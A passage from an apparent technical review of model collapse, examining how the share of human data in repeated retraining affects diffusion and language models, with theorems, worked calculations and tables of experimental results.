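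The share of human data needed to limit the risk also depended on the type of model. In one test with points on a plane, the rare group made up 15 percent of the human data and lay far from the common one. The method predicted that keeping the risk at 20 percent would require 81 to 91 percent human data for a diffusion model and 31 to 59 percent for an autoregressive model, which generates one coordinate at a time. Full runs were consistent with both predictions, although they left a wider range for the autoregressive model.

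These percentages are for training sets of 128 items. If a category makes up 5 percent of the human data, a round with 40 human items contains two examples of it on average and has a 13 percent chance of containing none. With 12,800 training items and the same share of human data, a round would contain about 200 examples on average. The category would then be much less likely to be lost by chance, but the bias from sampling at a low temperature would be just as large.

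## Image models: diffusion bounds and measured sweeps

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it in each of many small steps. Any step can introduce an error. The network learns the *score*, the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. In 2024, *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* proved an upper bound on the error when such a model is repeatedly retrained on its own outputs, but only for networks with two layers. Two papers from 2026 drop that restriction.

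### How errors add up

In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) study a loop in which a fraction *a* of each round's training set is fresh human data and the rest comes from the latest model, without labels. They measure the model's distance from the human distribution with the χ² divergence, the squared relative error in the model's probabilities, averaged over the human data. As in Hardt's formula, mixing in human data multiplies each error by 1 − *a*, so it multiplies the divergence by (1 − *a*)².

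Training then adds new error, because the network learns the mixture's score imperfectly. Let *e* be the squared score error of a round. Up to constant factors and a fixed offset, Khelifa's group prove that

divergence after N rounds ≈ e_N + (1 − a)²e_{N−1} + (1 − a)⁴e_{N−2} + …

With 10 percent human data, 12 percent of an error's effect remains after ten more rounds of retraining. With 50 percent, only 0.1 percent remains after five. If every round added the same squared error, the total would level off at a fixed multiple of that error, which is 5.3 for a human share of 10 percent. These multiples are the same as in Bakshi and Chakraborty's word-counting model.

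The theorem does not cover that constant-error case because it requires the squared score errors to be small and to have a finite sum over all rounds, so training must keep getting more accurate. If the score error stays above a fixed level, the divergence never vanishes. Khelifa and colleagues give a lower limit for the divergence, but that limit shrinks as the human share falls, so it can't be used to compare shares. The theory also assumes that score errors leave a detectable trace in the finished images, and it leaves out the errors from generating in a finite number of steps.

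Learning the score accurately enough may take an enormous amount of data. The standard bound grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For 28-by-28-pixel images, it is roughly 10⁶⁶⁶ images at the stopping point used in the group's simulations. The researchers expect the real requirement to depend on the number of ways images vary, which is far smaller than the number of pixels.

Their simulations used points from five Gaussian clusters in ten dimensions, with 20 rounds and ten runs at each human share. With 10 percent human data, errors more than ten rounds old still affected the result, while with 90 percent only the latest round mattered. Khelifa and colleagues report the same pattern for a network they fine-tuned on Fashion-MNIST. That evidence is weaker because, according to one description of the test, they calculated each old error's contribution from the formula itself, which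 would mean they assumed that old errors fade instead of measuring it.

### Where the loop settles

Even a perfectly trained diffusion model leaves a little noise in its images, because developers stop the denoising process slightly early, at a small time t₀. They do this because the score becomes unstable as the noise approaches zero. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) isolates this effect. The synthetic images in each training set already contain leftover noise, and the next model adds more.

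They prove that the loop converges to a single distribution, a mixture of increasingly noisy copies of the human data. A fraction *a* of the final output has gone through the noisy step once, *a*(1 − *a*) twice, *a*(1 − *a*)² three times and so on, for an average of 1/*a* times. This mixture differs from the human distribution no matter how much human data each round contains, unless the human data is itself pure Gaussian noise.

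The leftover noise removes fine features first. Khelifa and colleagues break the distribution down into components of increasing order. The second-order ones include the variance, and higher orders describe details such as tails and separate peaks. The share of an *n*th-order component that survives is

a·q / (1 − (1 − a)q), where q = e^(−n·t₀/2).

The table applies this formula with t₀ = 0.02, the stopping time in the group's earlier simulations.

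| Human share of each round | Average number of noisy steps | Second-order component kept | Tenth-order component kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 83% | 49% |
| 50% | 2 | 96% | 83% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 98% | 90% |

The loss depends heavily on the stopping time. If t₀ were a hundred times smaller, the 49 percent in the first row would become 99 percent. The researchers also prove that reducing t₀ towards zero over the rounds removes the accumulated noise entirely if training is perfect. In practice, the score gets harder to learn near zero noise, which limits how quickly t₀ can fall.

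Imperfect training keeps the model some distance from this limit. If each round's error is at most δ in Wasserstein distance, the final distance is at most δ/(1 − κ), where κ = √(1 − a)·e^(−t₀/2). With t₀ at 0.02 again, this bound is about 16δ for a human share of 10 percent, 3.3δ for 50 percent and 1.5δ for 90 percent.

Khelifa and colleagues ran eight rounds of retraining on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with human shares from 10 to 90 percent. The models approached the predicted limit faster when the human share was higher, and lost fine detail fastest when it was low. Early stopping leaves noise that adds fine-grained variation to a picture, so it cannot explain the lost detail. The researchers attribute the loss to smoothing by the trained network, so the visible damage came from ordinary training error that accumulated over the rounds.

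### Fixed and fresh human images

The best-known image sweeps are older than this theory. Alemohammad et al. and Bertrand et al. ran theirs in 2023, using generators designed between 2020 and 2022 and images no larger than 128 by 128 pixels. The thresholds they found may not hold for current systems.

Alemohammad's group trained every model from scratch. They trained StyleGAN2, whose generator learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real, on 70,000 photographs of faces from FFHQ, and DDPM, an early diffusion model, on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Besides FID, they measured precision, the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall close to generated ones.

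They also varied how strongly sampling favoured typical outputs. A setting of 1 samples from the model without bias, and lower settings give cleaner but more uniform pictures. When the digit models trained only on synthetic data, unbiased sampling made the digits illegible by the tenth round. At a setting of 0.8, the digits stayed realistic, but the models ended up producing little more than one version of each digit.

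Adding the original human data to every round slowed the decline but did not stop it. For faces, the researchers kept all 70,000 photographs and added 70,000 synthetic faces per round to a growing pool, so the human share fell from one half in the second round to 17 percent in the sixth. For digits, they combined all 60,000 originals with 60,000 images from the latest model, which kept the human share at one half for about ten rounds. FID rose in both loops. Biased sampling made the digit results much worse. The FID axes on the published graphs extend to about 1.4 for a sampling setting of 0.8, 4 for 0.66 and 10 for 0.5.

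Fresh human data changed the outcome. In another digit loop, each round used 2,000 new human images and 2,000 synthetic ones, with unbiased sampling. FID settled at the same level whether the first model had trained on 2,000 images or 3,000. The effect of the starting point faded, as expected from the discounted sum above.

### How much synthetic data fresh human data can absorb

Alemohammad and colleagues also looked for the largest amount of synthetic data that a fresh-data loop can use before it does worse than the new human data alone. They measured this threshold on a 100-dimensional Gaussian model, not on images. In that model, a loop that crosses the threshold still levels off, but at a worse result than each round's human data would give by itself.

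With unbiased sampling, synthetic data always helped, so there was no threshold. At settings of 0.7 and 0.85, it helped only up to a limit, and that limit stopped growing as human data increased. The permitted ratio of synthetic to human items could therefore be high when human data was scarce, but it shrank as human data increased.

A short calculation shows why. In this Gaussian model, a sampling setting *b* multiplies the variance of the synthetic data by *b*. With large samples, the model's variance then settles at

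a / (1 − (1 − a)b)

times the human variance. At a human share of one half and a setting of 0.7, that is 77 percent, and at a share of 10 percent it is 27 percent. Larger datasets reduce sampling error but leave this bias unchanged. Once a developer has enough human data for an accurate estimate, the bias costs more than the extra synthetic items are worth.

The paper shows the thresholds only as coloured maps, without numbers. A rough calculation for large human samples gives a ceiling of around 1,000 synthetic items per round at a setting of 0.7 and around 5,000 at 0.85. Both figures apply only to 100 dimensions.

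Even a slight bias matters when most of the data is synthetic. Alemohammad and colleagues ran a simulation with 10 percent human data and settings from 0.9 to 1. With any bias, enlarging the dataset eventually brought almost no improvement. At that share, the formula gives a final variance of 79 percent of the human value for a setting of 0.97, and 53 percent for 0.9. The researchers consider biased sampling realistic because developers nearly always prefer cleaner pictures.

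### Fine-tuning a good model

Bertrand and colleagues started with EDM, a diffusion model that other researchers had already trained to a high standard, and fine-tuned it for 20 rounds. In every round they used the full human dataset, either 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs or 70,000 FFHQ faces at 64 by 64 pixels, and added at most one synthetic image per human image. They kept the amount of training per round constant regardless of dataset size.

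| Model and data | Synthetic-to-human ratio λ | Human share of the training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 0 to 1 | 100% to 50% | Stable |
| EDM, FFHQ | below 0.5 | above 67% | Stable |
| EDM, FFHQ | 1 | 50% | FID may diverge |
| EDM, both datasets | synthetic data only | 0% | Diverged |

The boundary for faces matches the two-thirds share of human data in the stability theorem from Bertrand's group. This is probably chance, because the theorem's figure is conservative and the same type of model was stable with half human data on CIFAR-10. The evidence for faces is also mixed, because Bertrand's group show sample faces from a model retrained on half human data and describe them as similar in quality to those from a model retrained only on photographs.

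Two other generators, a DDPM and a flow-matching model, also deteriorated on CIFAR-10 when they trained on synthetic images alone. The group repeated the flow-matching test 50 times on 1,000 points arranged in two crescents. The distance from the true distribution levelled off at synthetic-to-human ratios of 0, 0.5 and 1, but kept growing without human data. None of these tests used a human share between zero and one half.

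### Four human shares on CIFAR-10

Turgeman and Tirer tested part of that range in 2026, with fresh human data in an accumulating pool. They trained a DDPM on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which gave an FID of 33.8. In each of eight further rounds, they added 5,000 images, a mix of new photographs and output from the latest model. They ran one sequence of models for each share of human data and attributed differences below about 0.5 FID to chance.

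| Human share of each new batch | Human images in the final pool | Final FID | FID with only that many human images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45,000 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 75% | 35,000 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 25% | 15,000 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 0% | 5,000 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Every share of human images above zero improved on the first model, in line with their Gaussian criterion. But the synthetic images never helped, since a model trained on the human images alone scored better at each share, with roughly half the FID at a batch share of 25 percent. The ordering was the same early on, when FID had fallen after two additions by 19.9 with all-human batches, 16.7 at 75 percent and 6.8 at 25 percent.

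Two design choices limit the conclusions we can draw from these results. Turgeman and Tirer trained each model from scratch, except in the 25 percent sequence, where they continued training the previous model at a lower learning rate from the fourth round onwards. That sequence later stopped improving, and a single run cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the new procedure. They also used 5,000 human photographs held back from training to choose the best version of each model, so even the sequence with no fresh human data in its training set received some guidance from unseen photographs.

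Their FID values should not be compared with those in other papers. The best model scored 9.7 when 10,000 generated images were compared with unseen test photographs, and 5.1 when 50,000 were compared with the training photographs.

### Is a fixed human dataset enough?

The number of rounds does not explain why Alemohammad's and Bertrand's groups disagreed about fixed human data, because the stable loops ran longer (20 rounds) than the declining ones (about six to ten).

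The training procedure is a likelier explanation. A model trained from scratch makes new errors every round and must learn everything from that round's mixture. EDM began close to the human distribution, and each round of fine-tuning amounted to only 20 passes over the human dataset, so it had less chance to drift. But fine-tuning alone does not guarantee stability. EDM still deteriorated without human data, and the Fashion-MNIST model that Khelifa and colleagues fine-tuned lost sharpness and variety at a fresh human share of 10 percent.

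The two groups also define failure differently. Alemohammad's group count a loop as failing if its expected distance from the human data grows over the rounds, while Bertrand's group ask whether the loop diverges. Turgeman and Tirer's sequence without fresh data seems to fail the first test but pass the second. Its models were trained from scratch, reusing 5,000 photographs, and FID rose by about 17 percent in total, with smaller increases towards the end.

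The two groups' results for faces are more alike than their conclusions. Quality fell in Alemohammad and colleagues' loop, where the human share started at one half and then dropped, and FID also worsened in Bertrand and colleagues' model at a share of one half. The clearest conflict is between the digit loop, where quality declined at a constant human share of one half, and the CIFAR-10 loop, which was stable at the same share. The loops differed in dataset, model, starting quality and training procedure. Neither group varied the training procedure while holding the rest constant, so the cause remains uncertain.

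A fixed dataset of photographs can therefore keep a good model stable during light fine-tuning, at least when human data makes up half or more of the training set. It has not been shown to do so for models trained from scratch, and it adds no new information as the loop continues. In Alemohammad and colleagues' Gaussian version with more than 100 fixed human items, one for each dimension, adding synthetic data always lowered accuracy, while moderate amounts raised it in their version with fresh human data.

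### What FID misses

To compute FID, researchers pass real and generated images through a recognition network, fit a Gaussian to each set of outputs, and measure the squared Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians. The score depends only on the means and covariances of the outputs, so two sets of images can have an FID of zero and still differ in content.

Rare content has little influence on those statistics. Suppose one category lies five standard deviations from the rest along a single feature, and a model stops producing it. If the category made up 10 percent of the human images, FID rises by 0.89 times the feature's variance among the other images. If it made up 1 percent, FID rises by only 0.016 times that variance, about 55 times less. Identical runs can differ by 0.5 FID, so such a loss could easily go unnoticed.

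In Bertrand and colleagues' EDM loops, precision fell and recall rose over the rounds at every ratio they tried, even where FID looked stable. Alemohammad and colleagues tested several measures on a toy distribution with 25 clusters, which gradually disappeared over 2,000 rounds of a synthetic-only loop. Recall tracked their disappearance more smoothly than overall variance did.

Recall is still a weak test for rare content. Losing a category that makes up 1 percent of the human images lowers recall by about one percentage point at most. A real image also counts as covered if even one generated image is close enough, so a category could become ten times rarer without affecting the score.

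The choice of reference images also affects the score. Bertrand and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 output with the photographs they had trained on, so a model that memorised them would score well. Turgeman and Tirer avoided this by using photographs that were not in the training data. None of the three sweeps tracked how often particular rare categories appeared, though Zhang and colleagues did this for bags in Fashion-MNIST. A human share that keeps FID stable may therefore still be too low to preserve rare categories.

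## Language models: the transformer bound and the measured sweeps

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and predict it one token at a time. In *A Theoretical Perspective*, Shi Fu and colleagues extend the theory of retraining loops to transformers and conclude that collapse can be prevented by a constant share of human data, meaning one that does not depend on the number of rounds. For a transformer with many layers, their formula can put this share above 90 percent. In experiments, language models have coped well with as little as 10 percent human data in one study but lost quality with as much as 88 percent in another.

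### How the error adds up

Fu and colleagues reuse one human dataset in every round. A share *a* of each training set is human, and the latest generator produces the rest. After *i* rounds, the developer trains a separate model, such as a classifier, on the final mixture. The theorem bounds the gap between that model's average loss on the mixture and its average loss on new human data. If the gap is small, the loss on the mixture is a good estimate of the loss on new human data, but both could still be high.

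The gap grows as the mixture drifts away from the human distribution. Suppose each generator's output differs from its training mixture by a distance *d*. Every later round dilutes this error by a factor of 1 − a, so after *i* rounds the total is proportional to

d × (1 − (1 − a)^i) / a.

| Human share of the training set | Multiple of *d* after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
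| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 18 | 100 |
| 0% | 5 | 20 | none |

These limits are slightly too high. The recursion behind the formula contains another factor of 1 − a that is missing from the final theorem. Including it lowers the limits to 1, 9 and 99, which are the synthetic-to-human ratios λ at those shares.

A short experiment can hardly distinguish a small human share from none. After five rounds, the total is only 2 percent lower with a 1 percent human share than with no human data, and 18 percent lower with a 10 percent share. The 1 percent loop levels off only after hundreds of rounds.

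More data can make up for a low human share, but the amount needed rises steeply as the share falls. Fu's group cites results in which *d* shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for diffusion models, where *n* is the number of items per round. At that rate, a developer who lowered the human share from 10 to 1 percent would need 10,000 times as much data per round to keep the long-run total the same.

### What "constant" means for a transformer

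The theorem also requires a property that Fu and colleagues call recursive stability. Suppose two developers run the same loop from human datasets that differ in one item. Recursive stability measures how far apart their models' outputs are after *i* rounds. This distance must shrink as the dataset grows, or one unusual item could change the outcome many rounds later.

For a simple generator with two Gaussian clusters, the distance is at most about (1 − (1 − a)^i)/(a√n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound levels off for any fixed human share above zero, and the researchers give 10 percent as an example of a share that prevents collapse.

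The transformer result concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The first prompt contains *n* human examples, each with an input and a label. The transformer labels new inputs, and the next prompt mixes these machine-labelled examples with human ones. The result therefore does not cover a language model that developers retrain on its own text.

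If one of the original human examples changes, the transformer's output after *i* rounds changes by at most about

(1 − a)^i × B^((i+1)L) / (2n + 1).

Here *L* is the number of layers, and *B* limits how much each layer can amplify a small change in the prompt. Every additional round multiplies the expression by (1 − a)B^L. Human data shrinks the change, while the layers may enlarge it. To stop the limit from growing round after round, the human share must be at least

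1 − B^(−L).

Fu and colleagues give the same formula in their remarks on the theorem. Its value does not depend on the number of rounds, but it rises quickly with depth. It also rises with *w*, the largest size (matrix norm) the theorem allows for the attention weights, because B = (1 + 2w)e^(2w). The table shows the human share the formula requires.

| Weight size *w* | *B* | 6 layers | 24 layers |
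|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 21% | 62% |
| 0.024 | 1.10 | 44% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 22 | all but 1 item in 120 million | all but 1 item in about 10³² |

The researchers argue that models usually have few layers, citing the six-layer model that Briesch's group used, and that a standard technique called layer normalisation limits the size of the weights. But even with six layers, the weight size would have to stay at a few hundredths for the formula to allow mostly synthetic training data.

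The condition is sufficient, but real transformers may need far less human data. The proof allows for every layer amplifying the change as much as possible in every round, while a trained network may dampen it. The formula also seems to lack a term, because it gives zero when all the data is human, even though two prompts that differ in one human example can still produce different outputs. Adding a term for this direct effect would not change the threshold.

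The guarantee is weaker still when synthetic examples accumulate. The limit then contains *i*!, the product of all whole numbers up to *i*, which is about 3.6 million after ten rounds. This growth probably comes from the method of proof, because accumulation keeps the error bounded in simpler models. Fu and colleagues draw one testable prediction from the formula, that developers with less human data should add more synthetic data.

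### Four repeated loops

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested a wide range of shares of human data over 20 rounds. The table compares their experiment with three others that retrained language models repeatedly.

| Source | Model | Data | Rounds | Human share | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT, 125 million parameters, fine-tuned | Wikipedia articles | 9 | None, or about 10% of the training set | Perplexity on human text |
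| Briesch and colleagues | 10.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 10,000 logic expressions | 50 | Shares of each new batch including 0, 1, 10 and 25% | Correctness; edits needed to turn one output into another |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned | About 12,500 instructions with answers | 10 | None, or a pool that falls to 10% | Loss on real answers |
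| Kovač and colleagues | Four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs | 20 | Many shares of each new batch | Quality rated by a larger model; variety of meaning |

Shumailov and colleagues measure perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Their first model scored 34 after training on human articles. Over the rounds with no original training data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, they saw only minor deterioration.

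This comparison does not isolate the effect of the human data, because the runs that kept some of it also trained for ten passes over their data instead of five. The group generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so acts like sampling at a very low temperature. They also prompted the models with passages from the original articles, so human text guided even the runs that never trained on it again. A different sampling or prompting method could change the result at the same 10 percent of human data.

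In Briesch and colleagues' experiment, the models' output became more accurate but less varied. All the original logic expressions were true, but about a fifth of those the first model produced were not. Later models made fewer mistakes, and when each model trained only on its predecessor's output, every expression was true by the sixth round. By round 39, the model produced the same expression every time. Checking only for mistakes would have missed this loss of variety.

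The number of distinct expressions was also a late warning sign. It stayed steady for about ten rounds while the expressions grew more alike, then fell to a handful.

Fresh original data slowed this loss in the growing dataset. After 50 rounds, variety had fallen by about 36 percent when the original source supplied 0 or 1 percent of each new batch, 22 percent when it supplied 10 percent, and 11 percent when it supplied 25 percent. The group ran each setting only once.

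In the temperature analysis by Marchi's group, a rare output settles no lower than its original frequency multiplied by the human share of each batch, so if the models learn accurately, variety should level off above zero whenever fresh data keeps arriving. Briesch and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that fresh data can only delay the loss of variety, and that they expect variety to reach zero eventually in every arrangement. Their experiment used a temperature of 0.8, which may explain why variety fell even with a quarter of each batch fresh.

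Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast between replacement and accumulation in much larger models, the three sizes of Gemma 2. For all three, loss on real answers rose over ten rounds when synthetic data replaced the old data, and stayed roughly level when synthetic data was added to the old data. However, the tenth model trained on ten times as much data under accumulation as under replacement. The fixed-budget runs described earlier removed this advantage.

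### When half human is no better than none

Kovač and colleagues fine-tuned a new base model in each round, choosing it from four candidates. Each model after the first trained on 4,000 texts from an accumulating pool. They then added another 4,000 texts to the pool, some newly sampled from the human collection and the rest generated by the latest model. They ran every setting five times.

On a large collection of general tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when 94 percent of each addition was human data. Both fell slightly but noticeably at 88 percent, and further at 75 percent. Raising the human share from zero to 50 percent brought no clear benefit, since the losses were about the same size across that range.

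The averaging models in earlier sections predict a large improvement over that range. The results may differ from this prediction because the measures had little further to fall, or because of how the group sampled text. They combined a temperature of 1.5 with a filter that removes any token much less probable than the most likely one. The filter can discard rare wording in every round, so some of the loss probably came from biased sampling rather than chance.

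Among the other collections, one set of Reddit posts lost both quality and variety, while a second set, taken from 50 high-quality forums, lost little of either. Tweets by US senators also changed little on these measures, but their political lean shifted, as a later section describes.

Wikipedia paragraphs deteriorated most when the share of human data was intermediate. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from synthetic text because it resembles what their base models tend to produce. In an evenly mixed dataset, the model would then learn mostly from the synthetic half, so it would have less to learn from than in a fully synthetic dataset.

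They tested this idea with a toy model biased towards even numbers. When the human data contained only odd numbers, variety fell most at intermediate shares, as it had for Wikipedia. The pattern disappeared when they removed the bias or put even numbers back into the human data. The simulation makes the explanation plausible, but they did not test it in the language models.

### Which texts need more human data

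To find out why collections differ, Kovač and colleagues divided four of them into 200 clusters each. They ran every cluster through two loops, one with 88 percent human additions and one with 75 percent, for a total of 1,600 loops. They then looked for properties of the human text that predicted how much quality and variety a loop would lose.

Quality held up better when the original texts were of higher quality and covered more varied subjects. It fell more when those texts were longer or used more varied wording. Varied wording was the most consistent predictor, with a significant effect in 11 of 18 regressions. This suggests that a collection of similar opinions in many phrasings may be more fragile than one with many different opinions in plain language.

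The group measured variety in wording with self-BLEU, a score that normally rises as texts repeat one another's phrases. Their finding about wording holds only if they reversed the scale so that higher values mean more variety, as their name for the variable implies.

In a separate test, the researchers sorted general tweets by quality score and ran loops on each group to get a rough idea of how much quality matters. The best tweets kept most of their quality until synthetic text reached a quarter of each addition, while lower-scoring groups lost much of theirs at an eighth. But the worst tweets changed little, probably because their quality was already near the bottom of the scale. Sorting Reddit posts the same way made no strong difference.

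In 200 further loops, each model trained on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together and then generated new texts of each kind. Only three of the 21 significant predictors of deterioration linked the properties of one source to changes in another. Plenty of good human text on Wikipedia may therefore do little to keep a model's imitation of Reddit posts from deteriorating. The experiment supports this inference only indirectly, because it varied the properties of the text, not each source's human share.

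All these models were small, and the group retrained them only by fine-tuning. Using up to 20 models per round instead of one did not change the overall effect of the share of human data.

### Mixing in a single round

Other researchers have varied the share of human data in a single round of training. Their experiments cannot show whether errors build up over repeated rounds, but they test which mixture is most useful to a developer.

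Some tasks need very little human data. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to check claims against a passage or answer questions about it. They replaced human-written training examples with ones from GPT-3.5, keeping the total number constant. On almost all of the eight datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90 percent of the examples were synthetic, then dropped sharply as they replaced the last human examples.

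Including even 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably gave better results than using only synthetic ones. On the WANLI dataset, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding about 17,000 synthetic ones. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the median estimate of the synthetic equivalent was only 237 examples, because performance soon stopped improving with either kind of data.

The conditions favoured synthetic data. GPT-3.5 based every example on a passage from the original datasets and had human examples in its prompt, so its output stayed close to human material. Answers in the tests were also scored for correctness, and a model can answer correctly without reproducing the range of human writing. A human share of 10 percent may be enough to teach a task but too low to preserve rare views or styles.

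Training on model outputs did more harm in translation. In *Regurgitative Training*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024) trained small German-to-English models on European Parliament proceedings. They then continued training on data that was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent human, with each model's own translations making up the rest. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

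A weak model that started with 50,000 sentence pairs learned more slowly even when only a quarter of the new data was synthetic, and each further increase in the synthetic share did more harm. For a stronger model that started with 500,000 pairs, the differences were small enough for random fluctuations to obscure them. The same mix of human and synthetic data can therefore harm a weak model much more than a strong one.

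Data from a stronger model can even work better than human data for a while. The weak model learned faster from the strong model's translations than from human ones through the first 19 batches of 10,000 sentences. Its progress on the synthetic data stalled at around 30 batches, and human data then gave better results.

Zhang and colleagues also found less variety in machine translations. For the same 5,000 sentences, GPT-3.5 used about 6 percent fewer distinct words than the human translators. Combining several models' translations helped somewhat but did not always match human data.

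### The number of human items

The percentage of human data in a training set doesn't show how many human items a developer has. Kazdan and colleagues examined the effects of number and share separately by fine-tuning Gemma 2 on 128 to 12,000 real answers, combined with up to 40,000 synthetic ones. A simple function of the number of real answers explained 59 percent of the variation in test loss, while a function of their share explained 34 percent. Number and share each had a significant effect after controlling for the other.

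Synthetic data helped when there were up to about 1,024 real answers, and adding about 1,024 synthetic answers gave the best result. The best real share was therefore about one half for a developer with 1,024 real answers and 11 percent for a developer with 128. Above about 1,024 real answers, synthetic data was harmful, and some purely real datasets beat mixed datasets that contained ten times as many real answers.

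This pattern fits Fu and colleagues' prediction that synthetic data helps more when human data is scarce. But the pattern probably overstates the benefit for a developer who has only 128 real answers. The model that generated the synthetic answers had apparently trained on the full dataset, so its output carried information from thousands of real answers that the developer would not have.

### The best mixture for pretraining

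Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of general text. In the Meta experiment described earlier, the best pretraining mixtures contained about 70 percent natural web text. Kang and colleagues also found that mixtures with 67 percent rephrased text did marginally better than those with 33 percent as the amount of training data grew, but marginally worse as the models grew. The researchers infer that larger models tolerate high shares of synthetic text less well, although their largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

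*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) suggests the opposite effect of model size. In training at a scale of about a trillion tokens, the best synthetic share was about 12.5 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25 percent for one with 6 billion. The researchers tried only three synthetic shares with the larger model, and 25 percent was the highest, so its best share could be higher.

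The supply of real text may explain the disagreement. According to the 2026 paper, real text is better and deserves more repetition, but each repetition teaches the model less. Synthetic text then adds something that another pass over the same pages would not. Kang's group compared model sizes at 50 billion tokens, an amount that web text could easily supply without repetition. If this explanation is right, the best share of human data depends on how often a developer would otherwise have to reuse it.

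In the two experiments, pretraining mixtures with roughly 70 to 90 percent human data gave the best models after one round. These results don't establish the minimum human share needed to keep a model stable over many rounds of retraining.

### Can a trainer know the share?

The researchers in all these experiments set the human share themselves, but developers who scrape the web have to estimate it. They can't calculate it from the volume of AI output alone, because much of that output goes into private conversations and never reaches the web. Kazdan and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. That is about 36 trillion words a year, more than twice the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training set.

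Studies of web text have to decide what counts as synthetic, which is difficult. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that machine translation already accounts for a large part of the open web. A person may have written the original page, but a machine chose every word of the translation that a developer scrapes. Text that a person drafts and a model polishes is hard to classify for the same reason. Two careful studies could report very different synthetic shares for the same pages because they classify these cases differently.

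With an agreed definition, a developer could estimate the overall share without identifying every synthetic item correctly. Suppose a detector flags a fraction *f* of the pages as synthetic. If it wrongly flags a fraction *e*₁ of human pages and misses a fraction *e*₂ of synthetic ones, the synthetic share is

(f − e₁) / (1 − e₁ − e₂).

If the detector flags 30 percent of pages and both error rates are 10 percent, a quarter of the pages are synthetic. But if the detector actually misses 40 percent of synthetic pages because newer models' text is harder to detect, the synthetic share is 40 percent, and the developer would have overestimated the human share by 15 percentage points.

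Small synthetic shares are even harder to measure. In Kovač and colleagues' loops on general tweets, the safe synthetic share was about 6 percent. Suppose a detector flags 6 percent of a dataset and misses a tenth of synthetic items. The true synthetic share is 5.6 percent if the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human items, but 1.2 percent if it wrongly flags 5 percent. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to know the detector's false alarm rate on the same kind of text to within a few percentage points.

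A cut-off date can filter out model output without a detector. Kovač and colleagues removed all general tweets posted after June 2020, the date they give for GPT-3's release. Most of the remaining tweets should be free of text from modern language models, but a developer who uses this method loses newer human writing. The group did not apply the cut-off to their Wikipedia text, which came from November 2023, or to one of their Reddit collections, which ran until January 2023, so some of their "human" data may already have included model output.

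Developers who generate their own synthetic data know how much they add, but they may not know how much of their scraped data is also synthetic. If a training set is one third synthetic by design and a fifth of the scraped remainder is synthetic too, the true human share is 53 percent, not 67 percent.

If different kinds of text deteriorate separately, as the mixed-source loops suggest, developers need to know the human share of each kind as well as of the whole dataset. A dataset that is 90 percent human overall could include a forum where models write most of the posts, and human text from elsewhere might do little to preserve the way people write there.

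## When outputs are selected before retraining

The loops described so far train on whatever the model produces, but developers often select the outputs first. In *rejection sampling*, they generate several candidates for the same prompt and keep only the best. They may use human raters, a reward model (which learns from human comparisons to score outputs) or a verifier (which accepts or rejects each output). Selection can also happen before a developer collects the data. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that produces four pictures per prompt. Users request a larger version of their favourite, and the JourneyDB dataset consists of those favourites.

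Selecting outputs before retraining changes the distribution the model settles on. Without selection, a model that matches the human distribution will keep matching it, but with selection, even that model's retained outputs differ from human data because some kinds of output are selected more often than others. A share of human data that keeps a model close to the human distribution without selection may therefore leave it far from that distribution with selection.

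### An answer that raters slightly disfavour

As an illustration, suppose again that 5 percent of people give the rarer of two answers. The model draws two answers at a temperature of 1, and a rater keeps one. When the two differ, raters pick the rare answer 40 percent of the time. If *p* is the model's probability for that answer, both candidates are rare with probability p² and they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The rare answer's share of the kept data is therefore

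p² + 0.4 × 2p(1 − p) = 0.8p + 0.2p².

A model that starts at the human figure of 5 percent produces kept data with 4.05 percent. If a fraction *a* of each training set is human, the loop comes to rest where

p = 0.05a + (1 − a)(0.8p + 0.2p²).

The table shows solutions to this equation and to a second version in which raters pick the rare answer only 20 percent of the time. Both versions assume unlimited samples and accurate training.

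| Human share of each round | Rare answer picked 40% of the time | Rare answer picked 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | vanishes | vanishes |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 4.7% |

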